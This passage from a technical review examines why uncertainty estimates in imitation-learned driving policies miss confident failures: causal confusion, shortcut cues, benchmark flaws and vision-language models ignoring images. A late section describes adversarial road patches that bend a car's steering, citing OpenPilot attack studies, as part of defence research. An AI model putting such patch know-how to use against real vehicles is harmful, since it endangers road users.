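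The evidence for step 1 is good. De Haan and colleagues found near-zero validation errors in their experiments, which show it directly, and the counts of frames at a traffic light make it plausible for driving.

The evidence for step 2 is mixed. Wen and colleagues trained five policies per task from different random starts. On the hopping robot, the policies' rewards averaged 293 with a standard deviation of 83, while the expert's reward was 1,780, so one unlucky start clearly does not explain the failure. But policies can get similar rewards while taking different actions, since two robots can fall over in different ways.

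In CARLA, the random initial weights mattered more, as the two policies that differed in how readily they stopped suggest. Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same policy 12 times and estimated the variation in its success rate at 23% on empty roads and 42% in dense traffic. The variation fell to 4% and 38% when the copies started from weights pretrained on a large set of photographs. Developers often use pretrained weights to improve performance, but these figures suggest that they can also make the members of an ensemble more alike.

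Steps 3 and 4 are inferences. Neither Codevilla and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues recorded the variance of an ensemble during a failure of this kind. Step 3 matters because the failure is silent only if nearly every member has the same habit. Suppose the light has turned green and the correct throttle is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all five members output values between 0 and 0.02, the standard deviation is below 0.01, and there is no warning. But if one member has learned to respond to the green light and outputs 0.7 while the others output 0, the standard deviation is 0.28, which a trigger could easily detect. The average throttle would then be 0.14, which might be enough to get the car rolling, and its speed would then no longer be a cue to stay stopped.

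A learned noise estimate would not help much, because it reflects the average error over similar frames. If the network treats all frames with a stationary car as similar, it would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.06, because it is wrong by 0.7 in only 2 of those 302 frames. The error at the green light is more than ten times as large as that estimate.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest available evidence. The researchers tested the ensemble planner of Filos and colleagues, in which several networks rate each candidate trajectory, and the single-network planner that the ensemble extends. Each planner drove 100 routes in the training town and 100 in a new one. The researchers counted an inertia failure when the car barely moved for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

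| | Inertia, training town | Inertia, new town | Collisions, training town | Collisions, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 40% | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| Ensemble planner | 42% | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Samsami and colleagues' causal model | 6% | 7% | 14% | 31% |

The ensemble was meant to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but it got stuck at least as often as the single network. This would be expected if the members shared the habit of staying stopped, but it does not prove that they did, because Samsami and colleagues did not report how much the members disagreed. A planner that prefers trajectories acceptable to every member might also stay stopped when some members rate driving off highly. Logging the variance between members in the seconds after a light turns green would show which explanation is right, and would be easy to add to such a test.

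### Making policies disagree on purpose

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy also relies on disagreement between policies, but these policies differ in the inputs they can use. It works as follows:

1. Split the observation into $n$ components, such as the pedestrian and the brake light. Each component either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs.
2. Train one network to act under all of these graphs. For each training example, draw a random graph $G$, hide the components that are not causes in $G$, and tell the network which ones are hidden.
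3. Let a mixture of the resulting policies act, and record the states it reaches.
4. In each state $X$, measure how far the individual policies $\pi_G$ are from the mixture $\pi_{mix}$:

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(X),\, \pi_{mix}(X)\big)\big]$$

5. Ask the expert what to do in the states where $D(X)$ is highest.
6. Keep the graph whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the brake-light example, two of the policies would behave like this:

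| Input the policy can use | Pedestrian ahead, light on | Pedestrian ahead, light off |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | Brakes | Does not brake |
| Pedestrian only | Brakes | Brakes |

The policies agree in the situation that makes up most of the recordings and disagree when the car has to start braking. A single answer from the expert then shows which policy is right. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all receive both cues, and they could all learn to rely on the light. They would then agree in both situations, so their variance would give no reason to ask the expert.

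On MountainCar and the hopping robot, the method found the correct graph with few expert queries. DAgger, a widely used method in which the expert labels the states the policy reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to earn similar rewards. Expert queries did not help on the Atari games, however. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays. A second version, which scored each graph by the reward its policy earned, improved the results in all three games. For a car, that version would require letting causally confused policies drive, which is only acceptable in a simulator.

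A larger obstacle is that camera images are not already separated into objects such as pedestrians and brake lights. For the Atari games, the researchers used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally with its own meaning. When they deliberately mixed the components on MountainCar, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They did not test the method on driving.

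They also did not use the disagreement score as a takeover trigger. Such a trigger would fire at the right moment in the pedestrian example, when one based on an ordinary ensemble might not. It would probably also fire when a harmless cue changed, such as when a dashboard light broke on an empty road, so it could cause many false alarms.

### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that policies rely too heavily on their previous actions but reject the causal explanation. Strictly, two variables are confounded when the association in the data differs from the one an experiment would find. Spencer and colleagues found no confounding in de Haan and colleagues' test tasks, because the policy could observe all the relevant variables. Plain behaviour cloning would learn the right action given unlimited data covering every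 situation and a network able to represent the expert's behaviour.

In the brake-light example, each time the expert starts to brake, there is a brief moment when the pedestrian is in the road and the expert's foot is on the pedal, but the light is still off. These frames show that the expert is braking for the pedestrian and not in response to the light. But they are very rare, so a network with limited data or capacity can get them wrong while barely raising its average error.

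According to Spencer and colleagues, feedback then compounds these rare errors. Suppose that a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of a drive with $T$ steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the policy would make about $T\epsilon$ of them. But an error changes the policy's next input, and in the worst case the policy gets every later step wrong too. Each error can then lead to up to $T$ wrong steps, so the total can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. For a drive of 100 seconds at ten steps per second and an error rate of one in a thousand, $T\epsilon$ is 1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,000, which is every step of the drive. The car at the green light comes close to this worst case, since one missed start leaves it in the same position for the next frame.

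Spencer and colleagues also questioned the experimental evidence. They ran plain behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert demonstrations and seven random starts, and it came close to the expert on most of them. Adding the previous action to the input made little difference on several tasks, but on a walking robot the average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 and the results varied much more between runs. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had reported that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

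This weakens the evidence from the simple tasks more than the evidence from driving. Spencer and colleagues say the standard benchmarks are so easy that they don't reproduce the problems engineers see in self-driving cars. They also concede that true confounding would cause failures even with unlimited data. Such confounding could occur if the expert reacted to something the policy cannot sense, such as a siren when the car has no microphone.

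The two accounts have different implications for uncertainty estimates. If feedback carries a car into states that the expert never visited, such as halfway onto the pavement, the members of an ensemble may well disagree, and an alarm is likely. But feedback can also hold a car in a state that the expert visited only briefly. The view from a car stopped at a green light looks much like hundreds of training frames. The scene is unusual because it lasts for a minute instead of a fraction of a second, which an estimate computed from one frame at a time cannot detect.

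The feedback account suggests a different remedy. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to find which states it reaches, then giving recorded examples of those states more weight in training. For the stuck car, this would increase the weight of the few frames in which the expert drives off. They prove that, if the expert visited all these states at least occasionally and the weights are accurate, the error grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. They did not demonstrate an improvement in practice, because plain cloning already did too well on the available benchmarks to leave much room for one.

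### Remedies during training

Several other methods try to stop a policy from relying on the wrong cue, which would leave fewer failures to detect. The studies of these methods measured driving or game performance but did not check whether the remaining failures came with higher uncertainty.

Codevilla and colleagues added a second output to their network that predicts the car's speed from the camera image. This forces the image-processing part of the network to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead, so the policy depends less on the speed reading. Some cars still failed to restart, but in the new town and weather the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It barely changed in regular traffic, from 54% to 56%.

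Wen and colleagues removed the information that makes copying possible. Their policy compresses past frames into features and predicts the current action from them. During training, an opposing network is trained to recover the previous action from the features, while the policy is trained to produce features that prevent this. The opposing network also receives the current action, because otherwise the policy would have to discard everything that successive actions have in common, including information it needs. A further penalty limits how much information the features can carry.

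With both measures, the average reward on the hopping robot rose from 293 to 1,086. The opposing network alone raised it to 683, even though the policy's error in predicting the expert's actions was then about ten times as large. A developer who selected policies by prediction error would have picked the one with the lower reward. However, Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the policy works from images.

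Samsami and colleagues' causal model, which had the lowest inertia rates in the table above, predicts the car's speed separately from its path. It compresses an overhead view of the other road users into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help to predict the expert's speed. It kept only two, and both mainly describe the cars in front. This selection contributed little, since a version that used all 128 variables got stuck even less often, in 4% of drives in each town, although it had slightly more collisions. The compression method mattered far more. With a method that did not encourage the variables to have separate meanings, the car got stuck in 77% of drives in the training town.

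The model also ignores traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues justify this by noting that, in their busy simulated towns, there was usually another car in front near a light. But the red light is the reason to stop, and a stopped car ahead only tends to accompany it. A policy trained this way might fail to stop when it is first in the queue, and its uncertainty estimate could not reflect any doubt about the light because the policy would have no information about it.

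Another approach is to use records of where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked the eyes of people driving in CARLA and penalized the network during training when its strongest activity was not where the driver had looked. The policy needs no eye tracking once it is driving. Trained on 71 minutes of driving across ten tasks, the method improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. These figures come from one trained model per method, so part of the difference may be due to random initialization. On 15 Atari games, with eight models per method, the average improvement was 13% on the normal games and 27% when the screen also showed the previous action. The larger gain would be expected if training on gaze reduces the policy's reliance on a misleading cue.

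Gaze shows which parts of an image matter, but not which moments. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem. The method also assumes that people do not look at misleading cues, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true. Drivers look at their dashboards, for example.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute causal confusion more to the training targets than to the inputs. Human drivers drift within their lane for reasons that the sensors do not capture, and a policy trained to reproduce this drift may associate it with irrelevant features of the scene. Their policy therefore learns partly from its own perception of the road. It is trained to choose a target lane, follow its centre line where the expert stayed close to it, and keep away from the predicted positions of other road users.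 On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 routes in CARLA, it completed 48.6% of routes successfully, against 15.0% for the model it builds on, but its comfort score fell from 46.0 to 12.4.

In merging and overtaking scenarios, the version trained only by imitation succeeded in 14.9% of cases and the full version in 54.2%. A version with no imitation term succeeded in 33.4%, although its trajectories were more than three times as far from the expert's. These results are only weak evidence about causal confusion, because a penalty for approaching other vehicles should reduce collisions whether or not the original policy relied on a wrong cue. Huang and colleagues did not test which cues their policy uses. A direct test would change only one input, such as the speed reading, and measure how much the planned trajectory moves.

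## Shortcut cues in current driving models

A shortcut cue lets a model give the right answer without understanding the scene. It can be a good reason for the expert's action, unlike the brake light in the example of causal confusion. Traffic cones, for example, are a real reason to change lanes, but a policy that changes lanes for any cone, regardless of where it stands, has learned a rule that works only for the roadworks in its training data. A test can also contain a shortcut, if a planner can score well without the information the test should require. Shortcuts and causal confusion overlap, since some shortcut cues, such as the car's own speed, partly result from the expert's earlier actions.

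Researchers have found several shortcut cues in recent driving models, mostly by changing one input and observing the plan. They measured driving errors but did not record an ensemble's variance during the failures, so whether an ensemble's members would have disagreed is an inference in each case below. In some cases they probably would have.

### The car's own speed and the navigation command

Developers have often tested planners in open loop on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the dataset. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives the car's velocity, acceleration and heading and a command such as "turn left", but no camera images. Its planned positions were 0.35 metres from the human driver's on average over the next three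 seconds. VAD and UniAD, two well-known planners that also use camera images, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 metres. All three had similar collision rates, between 0.33% and 0.37%.

A planner can achieve such scores by learning to carry on as before. To see whether a planner with cameras had learned this too, Li and colleagues changed VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions with other road users | Paths that cross the road edge |
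|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

When VAD was given blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, but the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's grew by only 9 centimetres. A wrong speed reading harmed its planning far more. With blank images, however, the planned paths crossed the road edge one and a half times as often as with normal images. Li and colleagues introduced this road-edge measure because the usual measures did not capture such failures. Ego-MLP does worse on it than UniAD, at 2.93% against 1.59%.

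The test also makes the speed reading more informative than it would be on the road. If the human driver in a recording has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the speed and acceleration already show the braking. When the policy drives, speed and acceleration reflect only its own actions, as in the inertia problem.

An ensemble of such planners would probably not reveal that the cameras had failed. If blank images hardly change any member's plan, they cannot make the plans differ much. Separately trained members would also probably learn to rely on the same cue. Li and colleagues found that their planner learned very quickly when it received the car's speed, and that the features it extracted from the images then clustered around and behind the car. Without the speed reading, the features concentrated on the road ahead.

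### The next point on the route

Many planners for the CARLA simulator receive their route as target points, map coordinates in the middle of the lane that are about 30 metres apart on average. The expert in the training data always drives through these points. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) showed that policies learn to steer towards the nearest target point.

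One version of TransFuser was trained with target points and another with plain commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average and never left it entirely, while the version with commands completed 56%. To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane, and the planned path bent towards the nearest target point. If the point is close, this shortcut helps the car recover from small errors by bringing it back to the middle of its lane. If the point is beyond a bend, the path cuts the corner. In two examples at night, the path led into the opposite lane.

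TransFuser also produces a map of the surrounding road as a secondary output. In one of these examples, the map was quite accurate, but the path did not follow it. An uncertainty estimate for the perception part of the network could have been correctly low while the car headed for oncoming traffic.

Jaeger and colleagues gave their improved model a kind of uncertainty estimate. It outputs a probability for each of four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), and the car drives at their weighted average. If the model assigns 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the car drives at about 17 km/h. Using the weighted average instead of the most probable speed reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.25 to 0.83 per kilometre. But the model still predicts a single path with no probability attached, so the estimate doesn't cover steering. If that path cuts a corner on an empty road, there is no obvious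 reason for the speed prediction to become less certain.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) reports the same bias in a successor to this model. When the target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke into disconnected pieces. When the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the policy steered sharply towards it and ignored vehicles and obstacles in between. Both failures occurred in clear weather, on open roads with little traffic.

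The researchers traced part of the problem to a small network at the end of the planner, which started from the target point's coordinates and had too little capacity to combine them with the rest of the scene. This network affected only the steering, while another part of the model predicted the speed without using the target point. Steering and speed matched in training because the car was always on its route. Off the route, the steering followed the target point, but the speed no longer suited the steering. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the model slowing down when its uncertainty is high, because the part that controls the speed has no information about where the car is being steered.

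Removing the small network and feeding in the target point together with the scene features raised the driving score from 34.1 to 40.7 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 long routes in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Also giving the planner the previous and following target points raised the score to 42.1. But the car left its route more often, because it no longer steered back to the nearest target point.

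An ensemble would probably respond differently to the two failures. A target point behind the car is unlike most of the training data, and the networks' incoherent plans are unlikely to match, so the variance between them should rise. A target point in the next lane is an ordinary input, so networks that have all learned the shortcut would probably agree. *LEAD* trained each version three times from different random starts, so the networks needed to check this already exist. It reported how their scores varied, but not whether the three networks planned the same path at the moment of failure.

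### When the test does the steering

Sometimes the evaluation software, rather than the model, steers toward the target point. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) audited the software of Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA test. Its default controller calculates one steering angle from the model's planned path and another from the direction of the route's target point. It uses the target-point angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is not tracking its path well. In some scenarios, this replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

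The researchers switched the rule off and tested two models on a ten-route subset:

| Planner | Driving score, default rule | Driving score, own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant 5 m/s towards the target point, no sensors | 48.57 | – |

More than half of UniAD's score came from the controller. VAD's score did not depend on it, but under the default rule neither model scored much higher than a program that ignores the road. Ten routes are a small sample. Only two of the eight audited models use this controller, so the problem does not affect every Bench2Drive result.

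The audit also found that target points were about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data. When UniAD was tested, they were typically 65 metres ahead, and in 13.7% of frames they were behind the car. Moving them closer to the training distance raised both models' scores by about 7 points. Some of the failures that Bench2Drive records may therefore come from a distribution shift that the benchmark itself introduces.

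Both flaws would distort a study of uncertainty. Researchers calculate the uncertainty estimate from the model's planned path, but the simulated car follows a different one. If the model plans a bad path with low uncertainty and the controller corrects it, the study records a safe drive with no alarm and misses the model's confident error. If the uncertainty was high, the study records a false alarm, even though the model did plan a bad path. A study that uses this test should compare each estimate with the model's own steering.

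The benchmark's comfort score had a similar fault. It mostly measured how long a car stood still (the correlation was 0.97 across the eight models), so a policy that stops at a light and never restarts would score well.

### The angle of the car

Camera images are hard to alter one feature at a time, so *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studies a planner that receives an exact list of nearby objects from the simulator and a simple map. The planner is not strictly an end-to-end policy, but its mistakes cannot come from poor perception, and the researchers could move or delete a single object and see the effect on the plan.

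In one experiment, the car was placed behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic in the other lane, and rotated step by step. When the car faced straight ahead, the planner waited. At about 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the predicted speed jumped to normal driving in all four scenes tested, although the oncoming traffic was still there.

The model learned this rule from its training data. The expert, a program with full knowledge of the traffic, pulls into the other lane only when it is free, and the dataset contains only successful drives, so a car at an angle to its lane always has a clear road ahead in the recordings. The angle results from the expert's decision, so this shortcut is also a case of causal confusion. Gerstenecker and colleagues had trained the model on examples with small artificial shifts and rotations, which weakened the rule but did not remove it. They had also left out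 the car's current speed, because early experiments suggested that it caused causal confusion, but the model still learned to rely on the car's angle.

The planner had also learned other regularities in the simulator. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planner learned to brake before the parked car moved, because it recognised the arrangement of parked vehicles. But the simulator times the parked car's move by the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed the move. The training data included no late moves, and when the planner's car was less than 6 metres from the parked car, the planner predicted a speed of 36 km/h and drove into the parked car.

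The recordings contain no example of a car that has turned out while traffic approaches, so no ensemble member could learn from them that this is dangerous. Members might differ in the angle at which their predicted speed jumps. If two of five members predict 36 km/h at 12 degrees and three still predict zero, the standard deviation is almost 18 km/h and an alarm is likely. At 20 degrees, all five might predict 36 km/h, and the variance would be low again even though the danger was greater. An ensemble might therefore give a brief warning as the car begins to turn, which would help only if the system acted on it at once and did not cancel it when the predictions converged. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained three copies of the model but did not report how their speeds compared.

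### Remembered places

After the nuScenes results, researchers designed tests that are harder to pass without observing the road. NAVSIM uses real scenes and leaves out those that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. The planner uses one moment of sensor data to plan the next four seconds, and a simulation scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In NAVSIMv1, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A simple network that receives only the car's motion and a navigation command scores 66.4 out of 100.

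Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, asked how much a planner could gain from knowing the place but not the current traffic. They took DrivoR, a planner that uses cameras, and replaced its camera input as follows:

1. Run DrivoR's image network on earlier drives from the training data, and store the resulting features with the position and direction of the car.
2. In the test, look up as many as ten stored memories from within 20 metres of the car's current position.
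3. Give these memories to the planner in place of the current images, along with the car's speed and other motion data.

The memories can contain the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not whether a pedestrian is crossing now or whether the light is red.

| Test | Cameras | Memories, no cameras | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
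| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

(The scales differ between tests, so only the comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

On NAVSIM, the planner with memories performed nearly as well as the one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues found that in scenes where it stopped correctly at a red light or a crossing, the car was usually already braking when the scene began. The planner kept braking and used the memory to determine where to stop. It also drove more cautiously where traffic is usually dense, which avoids many collisions within the four-second simulation.

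This worked much less well on Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and has to drive for longer. It failed most clearly in RealEngine when the researchers added road users to the original scene. The planner with memories then did worse than the one with neither cameras nor memories, though this test has only 21 scenes.

These results are evidence more about the tests than about planners with cameras. A high NAVSIM score does not show that a planner reacts to current traffic. Löwens and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary DrivoR had memorised places, by removing all Pittsburgh scenes from its training data and testing it there. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorised locations are unlikely to explain its performance.

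Uncertainty estimates cannot help the planner with memories detect a child on the road. If the car reaches the same crossing twice at the same speed, once with a child on the road and once without, the planner's inputs are identical. Each member of an ensemble therefore produces the same output both times, and the variance is also the same. Such a system can warn of the child only by raising the alarm at this crossing every time. A planner with cameras could do better, but only to the extent that its plan depends on the camera images.

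### One change to a familiar scene

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured how much policies depend on familiar details of CARLA. They built 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair shares the same location and traffic, but one route has an ordinary CARLA scenario and the other has a single change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average. For PlanT 2.0, it fell from 85% to 58%. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulator dropped only from 97% to 95%, so the changed routes were still drivable.

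Scores dropped most when the right response was one the models had rarely or never seen. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road on it, and the four strongest models went from almost perfect scores to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, did not react even though it has LiDAR, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it. In another scenario, trucks blocked the road. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed.

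Other changes showed which cues the models were using. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at ordinary roadworks and zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to zero when the warning sign was removed, but this is weaker evidence because it already failed often at ordinary roadworks. The models did better when they only had to slow down for something that looked unusual, with scores falling by 7.2% on average. The models that detect objects were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles.

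The roadworks results suggest that comparing different models could catch failures that comparing copies of one model would miss. Copies of PlanT 2.0 would probably all depend on the cones and would all drive on if the cones were missing. If a car ran PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ side by side, their plans might diverge when either the cones or the sign was missing, because the two models seem to depend on different cues. The wall is a harder case, because four quite different models all failed. Even there, their plans may have differed, and a difference would trigger an alarm even if both plans led to a crash. SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model, tried to change lanes at one wall and followed the road in the photograph at another.

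PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% more slowly past objects that were not in their way. *Fail2Drive* interprets this as a sign of uncertainty but measured only speed. If that interpretation is right, the models were more uncertain near harmless roadworks in the next lane, where an alarm would be unnecessary, yet they did not slow enough to avoid hitting the wall.

### Plausible answers without usable images

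Some recent driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. Such a model can use the question as a shortcut and answer without relying on the image. For example, if someone asks whether the driver should slow down near a school, "yes" is a sensible answer whatever the image shows.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, using clear images, 15 kinds of damaged images, and no images. The models often scored about as well without images as with them, because they gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the text. They mentioned image damage only when asked about it directly.

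Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six open models on yes-or-no questions such as whether to turn on the headlights. When they replaced the image with a blank one, the models often still gave confident driving advice, though some sometimes declined to answer. When they added fog, rain or snow to pictures of clear days, the models changed 29% of their answers on average. The ideal figure is unclear, since fog does not change whether there is a traffic light, but the models varied widely, from 13% to 39%. The least sensitive model also tended to answer "yes" whatever the picture showed. It was right in 76% of cases where the correct answer was "yes" and 47% where it was "no".

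"Confident" here describes the wording of the answers. The researchers did not report the probabilities the models assigned to them, which may have been lower for blank images. There is some reason to doubt this, because the models still receive the question when the camera fails. If several models have learned to answer from the question's wording, they will agree, and each may assign its answer a high probability.

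*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) came closer to testing whether a model can detect that it lacks information. A model passed only if it answered when the visible evidence was sufficient, declined when it was not, and located all the relevant evidence. The best model without special training answered 67% of questions correctly when the evidence was strong, but met the full standard on only 22% of them.

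The models in these studies answered questions but did not control a car. The six that Gangisetty and colleagues tested are also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may use images better. SimLingo, which does drive, showed a related fault in *Fail2Drive*. When pedestrians were walking along its lane, it often described a nonexistent car or cyclist and planned to follow it. SimLingo collided in 87% of these drives.

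### Why confidence can look well calibrated

A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, for instance in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Developers usually check this on a benchmark. If the benchmark rewards a shortcut, a model can pass the check without using any input from the road.

Xie and colleagues report that in the dataset they started from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's next movement. They balanced the answers in their own test. A model that ignores the image and always answers "going straight" with 78.6% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the original data, but it would be wrong with the same confidence in every scene where the car has to turn.

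Suppose a driving policy is right exactly when its shortcut cue holds, and the cue holds in 98% of benchmark scenes. If the policy always reports 98% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark. On roads where the cue holds in only 80% of scenes, it makes errors ten times as often but still reports 98% confidence.

Thresholds have the same weakness when developers set them from normal driving, as Grewal and colleagues did. The cue works in normal driving, so uncertainty scores are low, false alarms are rare, and the problem doesn't show. A benchmark like NAVSIMv1 may not reveal it later either. A planner that cannot see the current traffic scores only 2.6 points lower on NAVSIMv1 than one that can, so the benchmark contains few of the failures an alarm would need to catch.

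Paired routes like those in *Fail2Drive* offer a better test. Researchers could run an ensemble on both routes of each pair and compare the alarms. If the success rate falls from 85% to 58%, a useful uncertainty estimate should raise many more alarms on the changed routes, mainly on those where the car then fails. If the number of alarms stays about the same, most of the additional failures are confident.

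## Adversarial patches and what they do to uncertainty estimates

Causal confusion and shortcut cues arise by accident, but an attacker can also make a driving policy fail on purpose with an adversarial patch. The patch might look like a road repair, a billboard advertisement or dirt on the back of a van. A human driver would ignore it, but the policy may plan a path out of the lane.

This is possible because the policy computes its path from thousands of pixels, and many tiny effects can add up. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels, each of which can shift the steering angle by 0.001° to the left or right. With a random pattern, the shifts mostly cancel out and typically total about 0.1°. If every pixel shifts the angle to the left, the total is 10°. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a designed pattern can change the steering when ordinary dirt of the same size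 rarely does.

An adversarial patch has to keep fooling the policy as the car approaches and its view of the patch changes, because fooling it for one frame has little effect on the car's path. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that limits how fast the steering can change. They calculated that one fooled frame moves a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour.

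How an adversarial patch affects an ensemble's uncertainty depends on how many members it fools. If the patch moves the steering angles of all five members 10° to the left, it adds 10° to their shared error but doesn't change their spread. If it moves only one member's angle, the mean shifts by 2°, and the standard deviation rises by about 4° if the members agreed before.

### Why a patch can affect several networks

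A pattern designed for one network often affects others, an effect researchers call transfer. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar visual features, so a pattern that disrupts a feature in one network can disrupt the corresponding feature in another.

How well an adversarial pattern transfers between planners depends on how alike their networks are. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners, three of which belong to the GTRS family and share the same type of image network and the same image preparation. The study added a fixed pattern designed for one planner to the front camera image, then tested the same pattern on the others. A pattern designed for GTRS-DP cut that planner's driving score from 0.87 to 0.09 (out of 1), but cut GTRS-Dense's only from 0.86 to 0.78. There was almost no transfer between the GTRS family and the fourth planner,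 DiffusionDrive, which uses a different image network and a lower resolution.

The members of a deep ensemble are normally more alike than the GTRS planners, so a patch that fools one member will probably affect the others, though perhaps not equally. An attacker who has a car of the same model may also have access to every member, and would then not need to rely on the patch transferring from one member to another.

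### Using uncertainty against road patches

The best direct evidence that uncertainty can help comes from *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021). It tested road patches of the kind that Sato and colleagues had developed, again on OpenPilot. "End-to-end" in the title means that the study followed the attack from the camera to the steering, but the system itself had separate parts for perception, planning and control.

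OpenPilot's network detected the left and right lane lines and also predicted a path directly. It gave each lane line a confidence score, which the planner used to weight the lines against the predicted path.

Jiao and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not tamper with the car's software but knew how the system worked and could drive the same model of car to collect data. The attacker could also place a patch on the road that looked harmless to human drivers.

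The confidence scores dropped sharply as the car approached the patch, but stayed fairly stable in normal driving and when the researchers added noise that did not affect the car. Low confidence in one output helps only if the car has something more reliable to use instead. In the original system, the drop didn't protect the car because it made the planner rely more on the predicted path, which the patch had also bent.

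The researchers changed the system to work as follows:

1. For 192 points along the lane lines, estimate one variance that the network has learned to predict and another from 20 passes of MC dropout, and add the two.
2. If overall confidence falls below a threshold, use the lane lines from whichever of the last seven frames had the highest confidence.
3. Narrow the lane by one standard deviation on each side. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the area that counts as safe tapers ahead of the car.
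4. Plan a path that gives more weight to the less uncertain lane line, and brake.

In a simulator, the patches pushed the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways under the original system, enough to leave the lane. Under the modified system, the car moved only 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane, a reduction of 55% to 90% depending on the patch. On recorded images of a straight motorway, with a simple model of the car's motion, the reduction was about 67%.

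These results do not show how much the uncertainty estimate itself contributed, because the braking and the stored frames also helped once the confidence score had set off the response. The stored frames cover only 0.35 seconds, or 7 metres at the test speed, and one test patch was 96 metres long, so every stored frame would soon show the patch. Jiao and colleagues did not report how often confidence would fall below the threshold in ordinary driving, where each false alarm would make the car brake.

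The study showed that a patch can raise a network's uncertainty and that a car can use that increase, but it tested a lane-centring system from 2021, so it provides little evidence of how current planners would respond.

### Attacks on planners that score their own trajectories

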